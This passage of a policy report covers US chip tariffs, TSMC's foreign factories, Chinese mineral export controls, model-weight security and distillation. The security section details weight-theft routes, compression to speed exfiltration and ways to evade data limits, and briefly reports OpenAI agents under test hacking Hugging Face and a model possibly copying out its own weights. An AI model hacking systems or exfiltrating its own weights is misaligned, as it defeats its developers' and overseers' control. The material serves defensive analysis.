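The proclamation also threatened a second, broader round of tariffs, with relief for companies that invest in American production. In September Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would pay no tariff and that others should expect one, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). By late November the government had not announced the broader rate. Separate tariffs that it proposed on 25 November would exempt chips, servers and most chipmaking machines, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones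 are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*.

Tariffs have therefore worked mainly as a threat, which would be expensive to carry out. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimates that extending them to data centres would cost about $180 billion a year. CCIA represents technology companies that would pay such tariffs, so its figure may be high. But American factories could not replace the imports for years, and data-centre owners would pay more in the meantime.

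Taiwan negotiated its own terms in January 2026, with its companies promising to invest $250 billion in the United States and its government offering credit guarantees for another $250 billion. In return, a Taiwanese chipmaker that builds an American factory can import chips free of section 232 tariffs, up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times its capacity afterwards. For example, while building a factory for 20,000 wafers a month, TSMC could import 50,000 wafers a month tariff-free. Chips above the quota would face a tariff of at most 15%, according to 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. Lutnick wanted 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States, which Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called impossible.

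The State Department is also trying to coordinate friendly suppliers through Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. Members agree to work together on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. The declaration doesn't oblige members to share supplies in a crisis, so its value depends on the mines and factories they build.

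### What TSMC makes in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell processors. TSMC doesn't publish the factory's output, but it originally planned to make 20,000 wafers a month. That could supply a large part of the AI industry, because AI processors sell for so much that the industry needs relatively few wafers. A wafer holds about 64 dies of the largest size. If 30 of them worked, and each Blackwell used two, 20,000 wafers a month would yield 3.6 million Blackwells a year, or about 60% of the chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Arizona makes far fewer than that, because the site also serves Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026).

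AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than chips from Taiwan. This matters little to buyers of AI processors. If, for example, TSMC's wafers account for $1,500 of a processor that sells for $35,000, paying 20% more for them adds $300, or less than 1% of the price. TSMC expects its foreign factories to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later, but that margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first Arizona factory already contributes to TSMC's profits.

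Packaging is a much bigger obstacle than cost. TSMC ships the vast majority of its Arizona chips to Taiwan for packaging, and aims to have its CoWoS packaging process running in Arizona by 2029. Chen (2026), in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, reports that TSMC signed a ten-year agreement in June with the packaging company Amkor to expand capacity there. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* reports that GlobalFoundries will make interposers, the pieces of silicon that connect a processor to its memory, in New York State from the first half of 2028. The GlobalFoundries agreement doesn't cover attaching the chips to the interposer, mounting the result on a base or testing it. Until all these steps can be done in volume outside Taiwan, a blockade would leave most of Arizona's AI processors unfinished.

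| Site | Process | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 2 nm | Late 2025 |
| Arizona, first factory | 4 nm | Late 2024 |
| Arizona, second factory | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, site not stated | A14, the generation after 2 nm | 2028 |
| Texas (proposed) | 2 nm or better | 2031 |

A Texas factory starting with 2-nanometre chips would be at least a generation behind TSMC's best, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*, which is also the source for most of the dates for future factories. Taiwan has also debated legal limits on how advanced TSMC's foreign factories may be. TSMC has 13 advanced factories and packaging plants under way in Taiwan, compared with five or six abroad, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

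### Japan, South Korea and Europe

Japan subsidises TSMC's factories in Kumamoto, the first of which began volume production in late 2024. TSMC now plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan. The Japanese government also supports Rapidus, a start-up that hopes to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027 although it has never run a commercial factory. South Korea helps its established chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, mainly through tax credits.

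The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 aimed to give Europe 20% of the world chip market by 2030. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors reported a forecast share of only 11.7%, and Intel cancelled a large factory in Germany the same year. TSMC is building a factory in Dresden, but it will make chips for cars and industrial equipment. None of these programmes will soon offer a full substitute for Taiwan's AI chips, though Japan's could come closest.

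### Why more processors may not mean more AI chips

Even a complete American factory and packaging plant would need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of which comes from South Korea. Memory is scarce everywhere because HBM takes, by Micron's estimate, about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. A rack of 72 Nvidia B300s holds about 20,700 gigabytes of HBM. The same wafers could have made about 62,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for nearly 3,900 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

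Makers of phones and computers compete with AI companies for the same factories, and TSMC says that rising component prices are hurting demand for cheaper devices. AI companies can outbid the device makers, but they can't buy more memory than factories can produce. An extra processor factory in Arizona adds little to the supply of AI chips as long as memory limits production more than processors do, as it already does for Huawei.

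Micron received a CHIPS Act grant and is building memory factories in Idaho and New York. It expects the first new Idaho factory to start production in 2027, but most of the relief from the industry's memory shortage is due in 2028 or later. Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan, so a blockade of the island would cut the supply of memory as well as processors.

### China's hold on minerals

The US Geological Survey estimates that China made 99% of the world's primary gallium and mined 36% of its antimony in 2025, The Straits Times reports in *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. Chipmakers use gallium in power chips and lasers. China is also the leading producer of germanium, which is used in optical fibre, and it refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, coatings and many other products.

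Beijing has added controls in stages, often after new American ones:

| Chinese measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for exports of gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on most sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the American military | December 2024 | In force |
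| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's October 2025 controls covered five more rare earths. They also copied the American approach by requiring a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Exports for making chips of 14 nanometres or below would have needed case-by-case approval. A Dutch toolmaker could have needed permission from both the American and Chinese governments to sell a machine to a Taiwanese factory.

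China suspended those controls after Trump and Xi agreed a truce at the end of October 2025. The two governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says China has suspended the restrictions aimed at the United States but has not dismantled its system of export controls (quoted in Voice of America, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The older licence requirements remain in force, so officials can still slow shipments by taking longer to process applications.

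#### From clay to an etching machine

A shortage of yttrium, one of the seven rare earths for which China began requiring export licences in April 2025, would reach chip factories through the coating on their etching machines. Miners in southern China and Myanmar use a salt solution to wash a mixture of rare earths out of clay. The metals are so alike chemically that Chinese refineries pass the mixture through hundreds of tanks of solvent to separate them. Other companies turn the yttrium into a pure oxide and spray it onto parts for etching machines, which carve patterns into wafers with plasma, a highly reactive gas. Without the coating, the plasma would erode the parts and particles would fall on the wafers.

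Refining is the hardest step to replace. Other countries have yttrium deposits but few plants that can separate it, and a new plant takes years to build. If coating companies had four months of oxide in stock and coated parts lasted another six months in use, toolmakers would have trouble finishing new machines four months after a cut-off, while existing chip factories could run for about ten. A cut-off would therefore delay the factories that the United States is building before it stopped those already running.

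A cutoff of rare-earth magnets would have a similar effect. The motors in lithography machines need them, but a machine that already has its magnets keeps working. TSMC is in early talks with suppliers about equipment with fewer rare-earth parts, according to a Reuters report cited by Observer.

The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cut American output by $3.4 billion, about a three-hundredth of the loss from a blockade of Taiwan. But a total like this can understate the damage from losing a part that nobody can replace quickly, as the Nexperia dispute showed.

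#### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips for cars and other products. The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. On 30 September 2025, a day after the American rule on subsidiaries took effect, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared losing the company's technology and production to China. A Dutch court also suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng. Wingtech denied wrongdoing and called the intervention politically biased.

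China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packages about 70% of the chips the company makes in Europe. Within weeks, Honda had cut production in North America because it was short of inexpensive parts. China then allowed exports for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025. The dispute between the company's Dutch and Chinese arms continued, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into its management. Nexperia's chips are far less advanced than any AI processor, but AI servers also need many simple parts. A country that subsidises only the most advanced factories can still run short of them.

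#### Why China has held back

China extended the suspension of its mineral ban in November 2026, a week after threatening countermeasures over the remote-access rule. Letting the suspension lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* suggests that Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told the newspaper that Beijing was being patient while the United States decided what to do, but that Beijing still had "many options".

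The MATCH Act may be a bigger test than the remote-access rule. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that restrictions on chipmaking equipment were likely to be "a pretty big red line". China has reasons for restraint beyond the truce, since cutting off supplies encourages other countries to open mines and refineries. The threat is therefore most useful to Beijing if Beijing seldom carries it out, and the threat will weaken as those mines and refineries open.

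### Do American factories make Taiwan safer?

Supporters of American chip factories say that if the United States made its own chips, it would lose less in a blockade of Taiwan and could resist Chinese pressure more easily. Many Taiwanese call their chip industry a "silicon shield" because the world's need for it gives the United States a reason to defend them, and they worry that the factories in Arizona will remove that reason. Both groups expect the United States to become less dependent on Taiwan, but they disagree about whether that would make it more or less willing to resist China.

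Neither effect can be large yet, since Taiwan still has the newest processes and nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging. The shield argument also omits older reasons for American support, since Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, eight years before TSMC existed. Supporters of home production have a stronger case that it would limit the damage from a blockade than that it would prevent one, because China's claim to Taiwan has little to do with chips.

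Whether subsidies buy too little depends on how likely a blockade is. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one during the factories' lifetime, that it would cost the United States $1 trillion, and that home production would avoid a fifth of the loss. The expected saving is $20 billion, much less than the $93 billion that TSMC could receive in tax credits. With a 50% chance, the expected saving is $100 billion. This calculation leaves out the value of the chips the factories make in peacetime and any military value of an uninterrupted supply of AI chips.

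The cost of subsidies is a better reason to change what the government subsidises than to end subsidies. A single large factory could make most of Nvidia's processors, so each dollar spent on packaging, memory and refining now provides more protection than a dollar spent on more processor factories. Amkor's CHIPS Act grant for its Arizona packaging plant was about $400 million, a sixteenth of TSMC's.

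Several milestones would show which side is right:

- By 2029, can companies finish AI processors in volume without sending any part through Taiwan? If they can't, Arizona gives little protection against a blockade.
- Do Nvidia and others keep ordering from Arizona when they could get the same chips from Taiwan without a tariff? If they do, the factories may survive without further subsidy.
- Does the cost gap with Taiwan narrow after the second factory opens in 2027?
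- As the American share of advanced chips grows, do arms deliveries and security commitments to Taiwan weaken? That would support the silicon-shield argument, provided no other dispute explained the change.
- Can refineries outside China supply chipmakers with yttrium and other heavy rare earths for a full year? Until then, Beijing could delay new chip factories even if Taiwan stayed safe.

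## Protecting model weights from theft

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets the benefit of the chips that trained it without buying or smuggling any. The public knows of few such thefts. But OpenAI employees have warned for years that the company's security was weak, and RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet stop a determined attack by one of the most capable states.

### Where the weights are

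During training, the weights are spread across the memory of thousands of chips. The training program regularly saves a complete copy so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. Researchers make further copies to test and adjust. When the company releases the model, it loads more copies onto chips in several data centres, some owned by cloud companies.

Many people may therefore be able to access a copy of the weights, including researchers, the engineers who maintain the clusters and some of the cloud companies' staff. Anyone who steals their passwords or takes over their computers could also gain access. If a copy is stored abroad, the local government could obtain it too. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with the state-backed company Humain, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.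 If SpaceXAI keeps weights there, the Saudi government could seize the machines that hold them.

Model weights are harder to protect when the model is in use than when a company can keep them on a disconnected drive in a vault, because chips need the weights in readable form to compute answers. A model with millions of users needs a great many such chips, and they must send replies over the internet day and night. The company can still limit who sees the weights, because users and most employees only need to see what the model does.

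### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation. It then defines five security levels, each meant to stop the matching class. The study draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government specialists.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation | What the defence adds |
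|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multi-step logins, software updates, access records |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers; encryption in transit; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few people with access; software that resists copying; two independent layers of defence |
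| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; confidential computing; four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top-secret material; eight layers |

The budgets understate what states can do. A leading state has already spent years building tools and getting into networks, so one more attack costs it relatively little. RAND estimates that such a state can mount SL4-level operations more than 100 times a year, but reserves SL5-level operations for a handful of targets.

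RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them. Attackers have used the vast majority of these against real systems.

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that the company hasn't yet fixed |
| Taking over accounts | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access system | 4 | Using a weakness that someone built into a security product |
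| Going round the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy |
| Methods specific to AI | 5 | Attacking software used for machine learning, or copying the model through its outputs |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with a supplier's product |
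| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

Strength against one type of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A company with flawless software could still lose its weights to a bribed administrator. RAND rated eight of the 38 routes as probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may overlook them.

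The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### What each defence stops

Reducing the number of people with access to a model's weights leaves a spy fewer employees to bribe or impersonate. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a thief or falling victim to one in a given year. The chance of at least one compromise that year is then 63% if 1,000 people have access, but 3% if 30 do. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a number in the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers run and study a model without copying its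 weights makes it easier to restrict access.

Two-person approval stops an employee who acts alone or a hacker with one stolen account. It fails if two employees conspire or a hacker takes over both accounts, so it works best when the two people use separate, well-protected devices.

Confidential computing protects the weights while a chip is using them, when ordinary encryption no longer does. The chip first proves its identity and firmware with a signature from its built-in key. A separate server then sends it the key to the weights, and the chip decrypts them in a part of its memory that the rest of the computer can't read. A hacker who controls the computer, or a cloud company's administrator, sees only scrambled data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the method, although it wasn't ready for commercial use in 2024. The method doesn't help if approved software leaks the weights.

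Hardware protections for model weights still have gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor to keep their memory private, and that chipmakers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. A hardened chip would control its own memory and could erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE proposed an open standard that would make weights usable only on approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

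Physical security protects against people who can get near the machines. Guards and searches make it harder to plant a device, and metal shielding keeps electromagnetic signals from leaking out of the room. These measures do not stop a remote hacker, who has to send the weights out over the network.

### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. A thief could copy it out in about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second, perhaps before anyone noticed. If a device at the edge of the data centre limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft takes about 116 days. The device should enforce the limit in hardware, because a hacker could switch off a software limit.

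A thief can steal the weights faster by compressing the file first. Companies already compress models, but they need the compressed version to run quickly. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) dropped that requirement and compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. They then repaired the damage with further training, using about 0.01% as much data as the original training. The model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge was only 1.6% lower.

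Brown and colleagues also give a simple formula for the chance that a thief finishes before the company notices:

Chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection)^(days needed)

The table applies it to the trillion-weight model, with a 1% chance of detection each day.

| Bits per weight | File size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 100 kilobytes a second | Chance of success at the slower speed |
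|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 gigabytes | 2.2 hours | 116 days | 31% |
| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 17 days | 85% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 gigabytes | 100 seconds | 35 hours | 99% |

The bottom row is speculative. Brown and colleagues think larger models may compress that far because one model's weights still closely resembled the originals when shrunk to 0.1 bits each, which is weaker evidence than a test of a repaired model. They also got less impressive results with a 7-billion-weight model, which scored 48.5% on the knowledge test at about 1.5 bits per weight after much lighter repairs, compared with about 70% for the original.

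A patient attacker can succeed without compression. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, a thief who takes 116 days finishes copying the file undetected 89% of the time. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most advanced hackers last years before anyone discovers them. A speed limit therefore needs to be combined with good monitoring or set much lower.

A limit on the rate of outgoing data can be tighter if customers receive only text. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user gets ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 100 kilobytes a second would carry the replies for nearly 290,000 users. But a single 1-megabyte image takes as much data as a month of text for one user, and video takes far more. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought them ineffective and very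 harmful to legitimate business.

If replies to customers already use most of the allowance for outgoing data, a thief has to hide the weights inside those replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes having a second server check whether the model would have produced each reply. The researchers calculate that this would lengthen a theft from two days to over a year. The check only detects hidden data, but a company could withhold any reply that fails and generate a new one. Brown and colleagues also recommend hiding an identifying mark in the weights. This costs little and can help trace a leaked copy, though only after the theft.

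### Work towards SL5

In March 2025 a group of engineers and security specialists founded the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force. Its participants include people from AI companies, chipmakers and data centres, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Two months after the launch, in a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said the group wanted American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years. The group's first draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, sets a target of 2028 or 2029 for companies to be able to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft starts with buildings and chips because suitable ones take years to produce.

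Under the draft, the weights would stay in "enclaves", each inside a single building. An enclave could exchange small amounts of data with a wider research network that also has no link to the outside world. Only software that the company had tested and signed could run next to the weights. The protected areas would have no microphones or wireless devices and, where safety rules allowed, no windows. At least two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be present at all times. Anything over the limit on outgoing data would leave on an encrypted drive.

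This plan would protect a model that a company uses for its own work, such as the draft's main example, a model that can automate AI research. A model that serves the public needs an internet connection, so a company would have to keep its best model to itself or protect it less well. The rules might also rule out training one model across several data centres, because the chips in different buildings would have to exchange more data than the rules allow.

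Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect that an enemy has tampered with training data. They also ask whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand the best state hackers.

Even perfect protection for weights would leave a company's research methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them, six more than for weights. Methods are harder to protect because they are scattered across code, messages and people's memories, and a spy may learn one from a short conversation. RAND thinks companies can reduce the risk a good deal, often with measures that most frontier developers may already use. A thief with the methods and enough chips can train new models instead of relying on one stolen copy.

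### What the companies promise

The main American developers describe their security in voluntary safety policies. The versions they published in 2025 differ in how much they promise.

| Company | Document | Position on security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 announcement and policy, May 2025 | Has protections meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state attackers |
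| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Requires strong controls for models with dangerous abilities and lists outside audits among them; doesn't use RAND's levels |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Recommends protection close to RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | For the most dangerous models, allows access to a few experts and prevents theft as far as is technically and commercially practical |
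| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Says its security can stop a motivated attacker that isn't a state |

Anthropic and xAI claim to have a certain level of protection, while Google DeepMind only recommends one and may not have reached it. Meta's promise allows for commercial needs, so it would be hard to break. The companies can also change their terms. About a week before Anthropic announced that it was applying its standard, it narrowed the range of insiders the standard covered.

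Nobody seems to have published an independent test of these claims against the attackers they name, but outsiders have broken into two of the companies. A Reuters article republished by The Indian Express reports that researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026, and from there into some internal systems, including the store that holds much of the company's code. In late October another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had reached Anthropic's internal message channels, where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records. Neither Hacktron nor Cathedral is known to have reached any weights, and OpenAI says it doesn't keep weights in the code store.

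Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Staff complained that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many unrelated projects. Some concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted storage.

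OpenAI had reportedly tightened its security by July 2025. Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа* describes fingerprint checks, offline storage for critical systems, and a rule that blocked unapproved internet connections. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. The size of that reassignment suggests that the earlier measures had left much security work undone.

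### Known thefts and espionage cases

The best-known leaks involved weights that companies had given others permission to use. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

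The main criminal conviction involved secrets other than model weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets for the benefit of China. When prosecutors first charged him in 2024, they described more than 500 files about the supercomputing data centres that train and run Google's models, according to Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*. They said he had copied the material into a notes program on his work laptop and uploaded it to a personal account. A data-transfer limit designed to stop the theft of a terabyte of weights would not have stopped him, because documents are much smaller.

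In the latest case, OpenAI found a recording device on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept oral communications. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, code or customer data (*Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, The Korea Times, 2026).

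Prosecutors say Alfozan, a Saudi national, often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. But the complaint does not allege spying, and prosecutors have said he may have wanted the recordings for his own business. His lawyers say he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was applying for citizenship (UA.News, *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*). A judge first refused him bail, but he was free on bond by 25 November (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

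In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4. Later that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned some board members that China could infiltrate the company, in a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

The short list of known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. A company may not notice that someone has copied its weights, or may choose not to disclose the theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. On the other hand, Chinese developers' public models still trail American ones by several months. If those developers had regularly obtained the newest American weights, they could probably have matched American models sooner. But the gap is little evidence about whether a government has stolen a model for its own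 hackers, because it would have no reason to release that model.

Known cases suggest that insiders and trusted partners deserve at least as much attention as foreign hackers. The LLaMA, Mistral and Google cases all involved people who already had access to what leaked. But such cases may be easier to discover than intrusions by states, so they probably make up a smaller share of all cases than of known ones.

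### AI models that can hack

AI helps attackers by doing work that used to require scarce specialists. Hacktron's researchers used an Anthropic model for their break-in at OpenAI. The size and complexity of OpenAI's code store may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search through it. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

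RAND's security levels could come to offer less protection even if a company's defences stay the same. If an AI model can do most of the work of 100 specialists, a criminal group with $1 million might mount an attack that once required a state with $10 million. The group would still lack a state's spies and its power over suppliers.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software and to watch for suspicious activity. OpenAI said it used its models to work out what the hidden recorder was and who had planted it. Defenders also have an advantage if they get the best models first. Anthropic has given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and several Chinese developers have reduced their newest models' ability to attack. But fixing flaws usually takes longer than finding them, and a company has to fix the ones it finds before that head start runs out.

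OpenAI agents under test hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, so a future model might also try to steal its own weights by copying them to an outside computer. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat. Their first draft has no measures designed only for it, but a hardware limit on outgoing data slows a model as much as it slows a human spy.

### Who should pay for security?

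Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what SL5 would cost. RAND expects cost and effort to rise steeply from one level to the next. Much of the burden would be lost time, because researchers would have to wait for approvals, test their code before it ran near the weights, and sometimes travel to a secure building. Open discussion also helps AI companies recruit people and develop ideas, so restricting it could make them lose talent.

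Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher who looked for traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, says AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. A rough calculation shows why a company and its country might choose differently. Suppose that strict security slowed an American developer's research by 10%, or about five weeks a year, and that China was seven months behind. For the United States, the security would be worth the delay if it cut the yearly chance of losing the whole seven-month lead by more than about 17 percentage points. The threshold would be higher if the thief lacked the chips to make full use of the model. The company might still refuse, because a five-week delay could let an American competitor overtake it, while the whole country would share the harm from a theft.

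A legal requirement for all developers would remove much of that disadvantage. Illinois has passed one of the first such laws, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. From 1 January 2027, it will require large frontier developers to safeguard their weights against theft and tampering, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of AI laboratories as its own national security responsibility instead of leaving it to business.

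A mandate can't give companies powers that only a government has. Thiergart and colleagues mention government-grade encryption equipment and trusted chip factories that private companies normally can't use. The government could also help vet employees and share what it knows about foreign spies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* therefore proposes a national programme, based on the conclusion of the RAND study he led that companies probably can't reach SL5 alone.

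Hendrycks and colleagues warn that defending weights against a superpower could drive away Chinese researchers and provoke sabotage. This is the main objection to such a programme, but it applies mostly to SL5. It is much weaker against SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and disloyal employees and doesn't depend on government secrets.

It therefore makes sense to require something like SL3 by law soon and to develop SL5 with government help. The law should name the attackers a company must be able to stop, because companies could meet a general duty to have safeguards with paperwork alone. An inspector could test compliance by placing a worthless file of the same size beside the real weights, under the same protection, and paying a skilled team to steal it. Some members of the team should start with an ordinary employee's access. The inspector could then publish how far the team got and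 how long the company took to notice, without revealing the team's methods.

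## Copying by distillation and the release of open weights

A developer can lose some of the value of its weights even if nobody steals them, because a rival who can send questions to the model can distil it by training another model on its answers. US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Other developers publish their weights, and the strongest open-weight models have lately come from Chinese companies. Much of what someone would gain by stealing an American model may therefore become available to everyone within months.

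### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a copier sends many questions to a stronger model (the "teacher"), discards the bad answers, and trains its own model (the "student") to predict the good ones word by word. The copier pays for each answer once and can reuse it to train every later model. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

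The teacher can also score several of the student's attempts at a task, and the training program then makes the student more likely to repeat the better ones.

Copiers especially want the teacher model's reasoning, the long working that current models write before they answer. If the teacher answers a hard mathematics problem with only a number, the student model learns little that helps with the next one. A page of working shows how the teacher divided the problem, tried a method, found a mistake and started again, and the student can learn to imitate each step.

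DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 has some of the best public figures on what distillation transfers. DeepSeek trained one copy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. It trained a second copy, the distilled model, on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's worked solutions. The last column below is the distilled model's lead over the first copy, divided by R1's lead over the first copy.

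| Test | Trial and error | Distilled from R1 | R1 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

Distillation helped most in mathematics and programming, which depend heavily on method, and least in science, which also requires a lot of factual knowledge. The student had only a twentieth as many weights as R1, so a larger student might have done better. But DeepSeek could use all of R1's reasoning, whereas someone copying a closed American model normally sees at most a summary of its reasoning.

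Broad knowledge is harder to copy. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), a study by researchers at Berkeley, found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style and impressed human judges, but improved little on tasks that the examples didn't cover. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Even 10 billion tokens of answers from American models would have been less than 0.1% of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Distillation mostly helps with the later stage, post-training, so the copier still needs enough chips for pretraining.

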